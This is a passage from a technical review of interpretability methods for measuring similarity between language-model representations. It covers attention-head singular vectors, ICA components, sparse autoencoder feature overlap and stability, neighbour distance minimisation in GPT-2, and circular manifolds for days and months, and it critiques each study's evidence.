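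Each term measures $x$ along one direction, $u_t$, and $y$ along another, $v_t$. The two-coordinate example has only one term, with $u_1 = e_1$ and $v_1 = e_2$. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when these directions match the properties that the model represents, called features.

The first experiment used a toy model in which every token was a sum of known feature vectors. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its attention head had to attend whenever the query contained one specific feature and the key contained another. After training, the top pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features. The same happened in a larger model with 20 pairs of features.

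Their theory explains part of this. With one relevant pair of features, the trained head's singular vectors are the two features after whitening. The singular vectors match the original features exactly if the full set of features is spread evenly, and only approximately otherwise. When the researchers made the features as uneven as they estimate GPT-2's to be, the average cosine between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75.

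Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, and only a few features explain why a head attends to a token, then only a few terms of the sum should be large. They used sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". In the relevant heads of Pythia-160M, the terms became more unequal during training. This pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values alone don't explain it.

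They also report that one to four of the 64 terms were typically enough to account for a head's attention in Pythia. This figure can mislead because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. For example, if the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −4, the total is 1 and a single term "accounts for" it, though all four are large. The comparison with rotated vectors is better evidence.

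The terms that mattered most were often among those with the smallest singular values. Keeping only the directions with the largest values, as Feucht and colleagues did with their summed OV map, could therefore discard the directions that a QK comparison depends on. Ranking the terms by their contribution to actual scores on ordinary text is safer.

### Comparing what heads put out

Another approach compares a head's outputs at different positions instead of examining the weights. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) ran 128-token texts through 12-layer BERT and took the dot product of every pair of output vectors within each head.

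High values were spread across the whole text in the first layers, while in the middle layers they were concentrated on neighbouring tokens. In the last layers they were common within sentences. One head in the last layer mostly linked repeated tokens, such as "airport" and a later "airport", even when they were far apart. Within each text, most of a head's highest values involved one token, and this token usually differed between heads.

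These dot products are hard to interpret as similarities between tokens. Each output is a weighted average of value vectors, so two positions that attend to the same places get similar outputs even if their own tokens have nothing in common. This is likely in BERT's last layers, where attention concentrates on full stops and commas, so tokens in the same sentence may have similar outputs only because they attend to the same comma.

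Vector length is a second problem, because Halevi and colleagues didn't normalise the output vectors. If one vector is much longer than the rest, its dot products will tend to be the largest in the table, which could explain why each head seems to specialise in one token. They also took the outputs before multiplying by $W_O$, where dot products and cosines are as arbitrary as those between value vectors. Multiplying by $W_O$ and using a centred cosine would remove both problems, though not the effect of shared attention.

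### Comparing the heads themselves

Before combining several heads into one map, it helps to know whether they read the same part of the token vector. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure this overlap. Each of a head's four weight matrices defines a subspace of the residual stream, which the head either reads from or writes to. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, each with $m$ dimensions, then

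$$\text{PK} = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The first expression is the sum of the squared entries of $U^\top U'$. The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other, $\theta_2$ is the smallest angle among the directions that remain, and so on. The plane of coordinates 1 and 2 and the plane of coordinates 2 and 3 share one direction, so their score is 1. Identical subspaces score $m$. In GPT2-small, heads have 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768, so random subspaces score about $64^2/768$, or 5.3. A real overlap has to score higher than that.

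The Composition Score, an older measure by Elhage and colleagues, also depends on how strongly each direction is weighted, so a few strong directions can dominate it. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared it with the projection kernel on 144 heads in GPT2-small, 36 of which have known roles in the task with two names. They ranked pairs of heads by the overlap between what the earlier head writes and what the later one reads, then checked whether the top pairs contained the known heads. The projection kernel averaged 0.40 and the Composition Score 0.27, where 1 is perfect and random ranking gives roughly 0.25. The kernel also had the higher average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. But for overlaps with value weights in GPT2-small, two other measures scored clearly higher than the kernel. All three models have fewer than a billion parameters. Many newer models also share key and value weights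 between heads, which complicates the comparison.

Two heads can have a high overlap and still treat different tokens as similar. In the four-word example, suppose one head doubles coordinate 2, another doubles coordinate 3, and both ignore coordinate 1. They read the same plane, so their overlap is the maximum of 2, but the cosine between robin and sparrows is 0.6 under the first head and −0.6 under the second. The projection kernel can show that two heads have access to the same information, but which tokens are similar under each head depends on how it weights the directions within the subspace.

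Yamagiwa and colleagues also list the tokens most closely tied to each head. They centre the unembeddings, scale them to length 1, project them onto the head's subspace and rank the tokens by the length of the projection. In GPT2-small, this produced personal pronouns for one head, punctuation such as "?" and "!" for another, and many words about politics for a third. The lists for heads in early layers were hard to interpret.

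Such a list is a quick way to find candidate heads for a given category, but it doesn't account for the sign of the projection, so a head could suppress the listed words rather than promote them. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked which tokens each head makes more likely on ordinary web text and found no meaningful pattern, perhaps because most of the contexts were unrelated to the listed words.

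## Finding subspaces without labels

A probe needs labelled examples, and a map built from attention heads needs someone to find the right heads first. Other methods need only a large sample of token vectors. They look for structure in how the vectors are distributed, so each must assume something about what makes a direction meaningful. Principal component analysis assumes that the vectors vary widely along meaningful directions. Independent component analysis assumes that these directions vary independently of one another, and sparse autoencoders assume that only a few are active in any one vector. Neighbour distance minimisation, a 2025 method, assumes that features come in groups, with at most one feature in each group active at a time.

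### Principal components

One way to measure similarity is to keep only the top $m$ principal components of the token vectors and discard the rest. This is the opposite of correcting cosine similarity by removing the top components. If the columns of $V_m$ are the top $m$ components and $\mu$ is the mean vector, the similarity between $x$ and $y$ is the cosine between $V_m^\top(x-\mu)$ and $V_m^\top(y-\mu)$. No other projection onto $m$ dimensions keeps more of the variance.

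However, the directions with the most variance don't necessarily capture differences in meaning. In the altered four-word example, the top component is coordinate 1, and keeping only that coordinate gives robin a cosine of 1 with stools and −1 with sparrows.

Ties cause a subtler problem. In the original example, coordinates 2 and 3 both have a variance of 1 after centring, and so does every other direction in their plane. The plane's two diagonals are therefore just as good a pair of principal components as the coordinates themselves:

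| | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | First diagonal | Second diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| sparrows | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| chair | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| stools | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

If we keep both components, the choice doesn't affect the cosines. But neither diagonal separates birds from furniture, so a researcher who got the diagonals could not isolate category by keeping only one component. Exact ties are unlikely in a real model, but when two variances are close, a new sample of text can rotate the components.

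### Independent components

The coordinates are independent, while the diagonals are only uncorrelated, a difference that variances don't capture. Knowing a word's value on coordinate 2 doesn't help predict its value on coordinate 3, because all four combinations occur. But a word that isn't at 0 on the first diagonal is always at 0 on the second.

Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from whitened vectors and looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. Here it would choose coordinates 2 and 3. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, use it to split cosine similarity into parts that a person can read. If $\hat{s}(x)$ is the vector of token $x$ after ICA, scaled to length 1, then

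$$\cos(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \hat{s}_k(x)\, \hat{s}_k(y)$$

Timkey and van Schijndel used the same split, on different axes, to find rogue dimensions. ICA rotates the whitened vectors, which changes the individual terms but not their sum. The sum is therefore still exactly the whitened cosine, with all its weaknesses.

Yamagiwa and colleagues named each component after the words that score highest on it, then looked at which components "ultraviolet" and "light" share:

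| Vectors | Cosine | Largest term | Share of the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (fixed word vectors) | 0.485 | "spectrum", 0.296 | 61% |
| GPT-2 | 0.576 | "light", 0.186 | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.699 | "light", 0.388 | 56% |

After principal component analysis, the GloVe cosine is still 0.485, but it is a sum of many small terms, none of them easy to interpret. For the two transformers, both words came from the same sentence, so shared context may account for some of their similarity.

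The products are also small for senses that only one word has. GloVe's vector for "light" has a large value, 0.230, on a component that Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled "boxing", presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. "Ultraviolet" has a small value on this component, so the product adds only 0.014 to the cosine.

They compare each term with what random directions would give, to decide which terms are too large to be accidents. In $d$ dimensions, the product of two random components has a standard deviation of about $1/d$, or 0.003 for GloVe's 300 dimensions. After a correction for testing 300 components at once, the components labelled "spectrum" and "chemistry" pass for this pair. But the test assumes normally distributed components, and ICA favours non-normal ones. If a component has a few very large values, large products will occur by chance more often than the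 test allows for. In GPT-2, "ultraviolet" and "light" also pass on components labelled "occupations" and "rainstorm", which is hard to believe.

Comparing models gives better evidence that the components aren't arbitrary. The researchers ran ICA separately on GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and could match more than 100 components with similar meanings across all five. Principal components did not match up this way. In GloVe, cosine similarity computed from only the few largest coordinate products for each pair of vectors also did better on word-similarity and analogy tests with ICA than with principal components.

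A researcher can therefore read the word lists, choose a few components and compare tokens on those alone. Yamagiwa and colleagues did this with GloVe components for food, animals and plants, and still retrieved suitable words. Finding the components requires no labels, but a person has to label them afterwards.

### Features that two tokens share

ICA can't find more components than a vector has coordinates. A sparse autoencoder can, because it only requires that each token use few of them. It computes

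$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\, d_i$$

where $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction of the token vector $x$. Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $z_i$ is how strongly the token activates it. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. In the popular TopK version, it keeps only the $k$ largest.

Let $A(x)$ be the set of features that token $x$ activates. The first formula below is the score that Bolik and colleagues used, shared features divided by all active ones, and the second also takes the strengths into account:

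$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A(x) \cap A(y)|}{|A(x) \cup A(y)|}, \qquad \text{weighted overlap} = \frac{\sum_i \min(z_i(x),\, z_i(y))}{\sum_i \max(z_i(x),\, z_i(y))}$$

Suppose robin activates "bird" at 3 and "singular" at 1, sparrows activates "bird" at 2 and "plural" at 1, and chair activates "furniture" at 3 and "singular" at 1. Robin's unweighted overlap is 1/3 with each of the other words. Its weighted overlap is $2/5 = 0.4$ with sparrows and $1/7 \approx 0.14$ with chair, because the "bird" feature it shares with sparrows is stronger than the "singular" feature it shares with chair.

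Both scores ignore how the features relate to one another. Without the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, the dot product of two reconstructions is $\sum_i \sum_j z_i(x)\, z_j(y)\, d_i \cdot d_j$. An overlap score uses only the terms where $i = j$. If the dictionary has one feature for garden birds and another for seabirds, "robin" and "gull" may have no active features in common, even if those two features point in almost the same direction. Including the other terms would fix this, but the score would then just be the ordinary dot product of the reconstructions.

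Splits like this become more common as dictionaries grow. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) also describes absorption, a related problem from earlier research. A feature for words that start with L may fail to activate on "lion" because a more specific feature for "lion" activates instead. "Lion" and "lamp" then don't share the feature for their first letter.

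This may partly explain why overlap did so poorly in Bolik and colleagues' test on human categories. For word senses, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) proposes a stricter test, with pairs of sentences that use the same word in either the same sense or different senses. Features that merely identify the token can't separate the senses in these pairs.

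### How much depends on the training run

An overlap score would be of little use if it changed whenever someone retrained the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched the features one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the directions that detect the feature and the directions that write it. Two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

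*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result than the Pythia study, from 96 runs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream instead of the output of a feed-forward block, had half as many features, and compared only the directions that write the features.

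The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones, so retraining probably affects similarity in spelling more than in meaning. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the vectors less accurately.

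Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the runs often find the same subspace but divide it differently. They made artificial vectors in 32 dimensions from 80 unrelated features and 20 features that all lie in one plane. The 80 unrelated features reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs recovered the plane itself better than chance.

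Whether two tokens share a feature can therefore depend on the run. Suppose each run has three features in a plane, and each token activates only the nearest one. If the features lie at 0°, 120° and 240° in one run, tokens at 50° and 70° activate different features. If they lie at 60°, 180° and 300° in another, both tokens activate the feature at 60°. The cosine between the tokens in the plane is 0.94 in both runs.

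The evidence from GPT-2 itself is weaker. Its unstable features lie in a subspace whose effective rank is about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of any set of directions, so some agreement between runs is inevitable.

Averaging the overlap over several runs, or using only stable features, should reduce the effect of arbitrary divisions. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often, and after brief tuning these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as the originals. Bolik and colleagues' category test would be worth repeating with such a dictionary.

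Stability is also a better check than readable descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic descriptions could still score well. Training with labels can also make features look meaningful. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) found dictionary directions that match grammatical roles, including one for adjectives that modify a noun. But they trained the dictionary to predict those roles, so the match isn't evidence that grammar emerges without labels.

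### Neighbour distance minimisation

If unstable features share a subspace, it may be better to look for the subspace directly. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the whole token vector into perpendicular subspaces, each of which should hold one kind of information.

One approach starts from groups of features that can't be present at the same time. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". A model can store such a group in fewer dimensions than the group has features, because features that are never active together can't interfere. Features from different groups do occur together, so training should push the groups toward right angles to limit interference.

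The method rotates all the token vectors with an orthogonal matrix $R$ and cuts the rotated vector into $S$ blocks of coordinates, $Rx_n = (\hat{x}_n^{(1)}, \ldots, \hat{x}_n^{(S)})$. Within each block, it finds the nearest neighbour of every token. Training adjusts $R$ to bring these neighbours closer:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{m \neq n} \big\| \hat{x}_n^{(s)} - \hat{x}_m^{(s)} \big\|$$

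The four words show why this can work. Suppose each block has one coordinate. On coordinate 2, robin and sparrows are both at 1, and chair and stools are both at −1, so every word has a neighbour at distance 0. The same is true on coordinate 3, so the total is 0. On the first diagonal, sparrows and chair coincide, but robin and stools are each 1.41 from their nearest neighbour, so the average over the four words is 0.71. The second diagonal also gives 0.71, for a total of 1.41. Minimising the total therefore selects the original coordinates over the diagonals, which puts robin with sparrows in one block and with chair in the other. As with ICA, someone still has to work out which property each block encodes.

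Huang and Hahn also give an argument from information theory. Nearest-neighbour distances can be used to estimate entropy, and smaller distances mean lower entropy. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole vector, so lowering the entropies of the blocks also lowers their total correlation,

$$C = \sum_{s=1}^{S} H(X_s) - H(X_1, \ldots, X_S)$$

which is zero when the blocks are independent. They call this interpretation heuristic. The standard entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distances and multiplies it by the block's dimension, while the objective uses plain distances, so blocks with a large variance count for more than they should.

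The number of blocks and their sizes also have to come from somewhere. For GPT-2, Huang and Hahn begin with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. After some training, they estimate the mutual information $I(s,t)$ between every pair of blocks and look for pairs with

$$\frac{I(s,t)}{d_s + d_t} > \tau$$

where $d_s$ and $d_t$ are the blocks' dimensions and $\tau$ is a threshold, 0.04 in their best run. They merge the pairs with the highest values, up to an eighth of the number of blocks at a time, and continue training. The process stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. Blocks can only grow, so a property that takes up one direction, such as grammatical number, will share its block with something else.

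### Forty features in 12 dimensions

Huang and Hahn first tried the method on a toy model whose features they knew. It had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The features formed two groups of 20. In each example, each group had one active feature with probability 0.75 and none otherwise. After training, features from different groups were at right angles, and each group took up five dimensions.

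Their method then received only the 12-dimensional vectors. It started with six blocks of two dimensions and merged them into two blocks of six, each depending almost entirely on one group. With 160 features in 32 dimensions, and with 400 in 64, the results were close to the true division but imperfect, because training sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one block.

### When features are not exclusive

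In the toy model, the groups were perpendicular because their features often occurred together. When Huang and Hahn left each group inactive 75% of the time, both groups were active in only one example in 16, and they became less perpendicular. Features that rarely occur together can share directions, even if nothing prevents them from occurring together. Having too few dimensions can have a similar effect. With four groups in only 10 dimensions, the two less frequent groups overlapped.

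The opposite failure, where features in the same block are active together, distorts similarity more directly. For example, if five features are spread evenly around a circle, at 18°, 90°, 162°, 234° and 306°, a token with the features at 18° and 162° has a vector that points to exactly 90°. Its cosine similarity is 1 with tokens that have only the feature at 90°, which it lacks, but 0.31 with tokens that have only one of its own two features.

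Properties can also be correlated without being the same. A city's country nearly always determines its continent, so the two have high mutual information, and Huang and Hahn expect that their method might merge them. The same could happen to category and grammatical number if a text mentions birds mostly in the singular and furniture mostly in the plural. The method separates properties that are independent in the sampled text, and these may differ from the properties the model processes separately.

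### Known information in GPT-2

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 in detail. In one, the model completes a sentence about two people with the right name, as in the example with Mary and John. In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Five tests cover information that GPT-2 is known to hold at a certain layer and position: the previous token, the position of the repeated name (at two layers), the name itself, and the last two digits of the starting year.

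In each test, they patched one block at a time with its value from an input where that information was different, and measured the effect on the output. If a single block holds the information, it should account for nearly all of the effect. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If $\Delta_s$ is the effect of patching block $s$, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_s \sum_t |\Delta_s - \Delta_t|}{2S \sum_s \Delta_s}$$

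It is 0 when all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 when one block has all of it. A huge block would score well just by containing most of the vector, so Huang and Hahn also divided each effect by the block's dimension and by its variance. The averages over the five tests are:

| Division into subspaces | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
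| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components, largest in the smallest block | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Principal components, smallest in the smallest block | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory, and their result for the previous token is far better. Patching one block of 64 dimensions changed the difference between the two names' scores by 3.60, and no other block changed it by more than 0.03.

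The lead over sparse autoencoders comes from the two corrected columns. In the raw effects, the two methods are practically tied, so clusters of autoencoder features also gather the information in one place, but in a larger subspace. The 0.71 is also the best of 24 settings, compared on these same five tests, and the settings ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. The autoencoder clusters had the same advantage, with 13 settings. The choice of text matters as well. With text closer to what GPT-2 was trained on, the best overall score fell to 0.61. (Patching part of a vector has general pitfalls too, which a later section covers.)

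### Which tokens come out as similar

To see what each block represents, Huang and Hahn collected about 1.2 million token vectors from GPT-2 and looked for those with a cosine above 0.85 within a single block. After the fifth layer, there were 11 blocks:

| Dimensions | What similar tokens have in common |
|---|---|
| 128, 128, 96, 96 and 64 | The current token or the last few tokens, in varying detail |
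| 64 | Repetition or the current token, depending on the text |
| 64 | The previous token |
| 32 | Position in the text |
| 32 | Topic |
| 32 and 32 | Unclear |

At a single layer, the vector for the token "a" in the phrase "under a different licence" has different closest matches in different blocks. In one block, the most similar vectors all belong to other uses of "a". In another, they belong to various tokens that follow "under". In a third, they come from about the same position, around the 118th token, and in a fourth, they come from texts about licences and permission.

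Among the blocks for recent tokens, one groups "John" with other uses of "John", and another groups it with first names in general. The second is closer to grouping by category, which would put "robin" with "sparrow", although the examples don't systematically test categories.

How a block groups tokens can also depend on the input. In the repetition block, if the current token is fairly rare and has occurred earlier in the text, its neighbours are other repeated tokens, whatever they are. Otherwise, its neighbours are mostly uses of the same token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the block may encode the current token when there is no repetition to encode, or that the method mixed two subspaces. A prompt that mentions "robin" twice could therefore produce a different grouping from one that mentions it once. Another block groups "for" and "a" with other uses of the same token, but groups "while"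 with other uses of the phrase "for a while".

In one of the unclear blocks, almost all vectors point in the same direction and differ mainly in length, so nearly every pair has a high cosine. This is again the problem of a large shared component, and centring within the block would be a sensible first step. Cosine similarity can also miss information that the model stores in a vector's length. The block may still matter, because a similar one after the ninth layer had the largest effect in a patching test, where it carried the position of the repeated name.

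People wrote these descriptions after reading examples, and Huang and Hahn sometimes lowered the threshold to 0.7 to get enough examples. The patching results independently support a few of the descriptions, including the one for the previous token.

### Models with about 2 billion parameters

Huang and Hahn also applied the method to one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They had no detailed map of these models, so they set up a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory. In the prompt, they stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asked which field his prize was in. The model can repeat "Literature" from the prompt or answer "Physics" from memory. Qwen gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time.

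The researchers then patched in values from two kinds of altered prompt. Replacing Planck with an invented person throughout removes the stored knowledge, while replacing only his first mention breaks the link to the false statement. In Qwen, patching one block of 256 dimensions with values from the first kind of prompt made the model repeat the prompt every time, while values from the second kind had almost no effect. A block of 64 dimensions showed the reverse pattern. Some blocks in Gemma were similarly selective. When the blocks came from random rotations, principal components or the original coordinates, those that affected the output with one kind of prompt tended to do so with the other too.

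A token's neighbours in Qwen's blocks can have little to do with the token's own meaning. In the 256-dimensional block, the last token of an economist's name is similar to the last tokens of other economists' names. But when only the first name has appeared, its token is similar to those of other first names, because the first name alone doesn't identify the person. In another block, which also affects recall from memory, a first name such as "Kenneth" can be similar to tokens that follow any winner of the literature prize, because the block still holds the field of the last person the model identified.

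## Measuring similarity when tokens lie on a curve

Most of the tests so far classify pairs of tokens as related or unrelated. The months of the year don't fit this scheme, because February is closer to March than to May, and December is next to January. If a clustering algorithm splits the year into January–March, April–June and so on, March ends up in a different group from April but in the same group as January, which is twice as far away. Days, years and colours raise the same problem.

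Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1, 30 degrees apart:

| Months apart | Cosine | Straight-line distance | Distance along the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.57 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 1.73 | 2.09 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 1.93 | 2.62 |
| 6 | −1 | 2.00 | 3.14 |

The straight-line distance falls further below the distance along the circle as the gap grows. Going from five to six months apart adds 0.52 to the path but only 0.07 to the straight line. All three measures still rank the pairs in the same order, and the angle between two vectors gives the exact path length, but only if the vectors are centred first.

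A curve that bends back on itself can also disrupt the ranking. Suppose seven years lie on the same circle at 0°, 50°, 100° and so on up to 300°, leaving a gap between the last and the first. The first and last years have a cosine of 0.5, while the first and fourth have −0.87. The first year is therefore more similar to the last than to the fourth by cosine, even though the first and last are the furthest apart by path length, at 5.24.

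### From cosine to path length

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) shows that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days and months in circles. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) works out when distances along such a shape match distances between the things it represents.

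In their theory, a feature is a set of values with a distance $d$ defined between any two of them. For dates, $d$ is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year. They first assume that each value $z$ has its own unit vector $\phi(z)$, and that a small change in the value makes a small change in the vector. A cycle of values then gives a loop of vectors, and a line of values gives a curve that may bend but never closes.

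They also assume that, for nearby values, cosine depends only on distance:

$$\cos(\phi(z), \phi(z')) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

The function $g$ can be unknown. Two identical values have a cosine of 1, so $g(0) = 1$, and for unit vectors a short step has squared length

$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\|^2 = 2\big(1 - g(d^2)\big) \approx -2g'(0)\, d^2$$

Each short step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the step between the values. Adding up the steps gives the theorem that any path along the curve is this constant times as long as the matching path between values. For the twelve months, the constant is $\pi/6$, or 0.52 per month.

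The second assumption matters most, because it requires a step of one month to be equally long everywhere on the curve. It rules out little unless the researcher fixes $d$ beforehand, because if $d$ is the distance along the curve, almost any smooth curve closely satisfies the assumption for short steps.

To estimate path length from data, Modell and colleagues link each vector to its $K$ nearest neighbours and find the shortest route through the links. They choose the smallest $K$ that connects all the vectors. With $K = 2$, the twelve months form a ring, and the route from January to July takes six steps of 0.52, totalling 3.11. With $K = 4$, the route can skip every other month, which shortens it to 3.00.

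One false link can cause far larger errors. In the example with seven years, linking the first and last would cut their distance from about 5 to 1. Modell and colleagues warn that such short circuits cause enormous errors and that researchers often have to remove links by hand, which gives them another chance to influence the result.

### Tests on dates, colours and years

Two of their three tests used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. The texts were dates such as "1st January" and sentences naming a colour. The third test used token vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, after a sparse autoencoder had isolated the part of each vector that represents years.

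The years lay along their curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the year and its position. But path length was not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out. Path length and the difference between these new values had a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

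They tried the logarithm after the plain scale failed on the same data, so the 0.99 is weaker support than it looks. Testing the formula on a model with a different release date would be fairer.

The dates fitted the calendar without adjustment, with a correlation of 0.97. For dates far apart, path length still followed the calendar, but cosine did not. The colours fitted a colour wheel only weakly. Both text-embedding results depend on keeping only the first few principal components. The discarded components often had clear structure of their own, so a calendar or colour wheel captures only part of what makes two of these texts similar.

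### Path length and the model's answers

Does path length also match how the model behaves? Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". They averaged the layer-28 vectors of questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities, then correlated distances along it with two distances between the vectors:

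| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of this advantage arises because both curves pass through the answers in the same order. Path lengths are sums of steps, so they will correlate even when the steps don't match. For example, if four items are separated by steps of 1, 1 and 1 on one curve and 1, 3 and 1 on the other, their path lengths have a correlation of 0.88. Longer sequences such as the alphabet make high correlations easier to reach. Curves with random step lengths would therefore be a better baseline than straight lines.

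Their intervention is more convincing. When they moved a vector along the curve, the model's answer shifted smoothly from one day to the next, but when they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

### Seven days or a continuous week

A smooth curve can pass through seven averages even if no vectors lie between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for inputs whose vectors would lie between the averages, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

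Positions between two days could represent the time of day, since Engels and colleagues had concluded that the circles represent time continuously. The vector for late on Monday should then lie towards Tuesday's. Gupta and colleagues found shifts in the expected direction, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When they moved a day's vector halfway to the next day, the model's predicted time changed by about a minute. Moving the vector the same distance in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

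In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the vector towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days, so these sentences didn't fill the gaps between days either.

They also repeated the steering experiment at layer 2. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, so the model treated the circle as seven separate states. Steering at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, gives smoother changes, probably because few layers remain to amplify small differences. The contrast in the rate of change near and between days was strong in Llama and Mistral 7B but much weaker in GPT-2 XL.

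Path length still orders the days sensibly, but the points between them don't represent times. Days are discrete, so the result may not carry over to colours or years, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

Their natural-text experiment used 32,799 web excerpts ending in a day of the week. The vectors for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. The researchers then made seven versions of each excerpt, one per day, and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. Context had mostly shifted all seven vectors together, so anyone measuring distances on such a curve should put every token in the same contexts and subtract the average within each context.

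### Finding a curve among other features

That correction requires tokens that can replace one another in a sentence, which song titles can't easily do. Their vectors also contain much more than a release date, so a nearest-neighbour graph might link them by artist or language rather than by date.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, treats each vector as a sum $x = \phi(z) + \eta$, where $\phi(z)$ is the point on the curve for value $z$ and $\eta$ is everything else. A standard probe predicts $z$ itself, such as the year. Modell's method also learns which function of $z$ to predict, by minimising

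$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w \cdot x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w \|w\|^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\, dz$$

The function $f$ must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out a constant. The last two terms penalise large weights and wiggly functions. The method then fits a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For months on a circle, the first two functions would be a sine and a cosine of the time of year. Regressing $x$ on each $f_k$ gives a direction $u_k$, and the curve is $\phi(z) = \sum_k u_k f_k(z)$.

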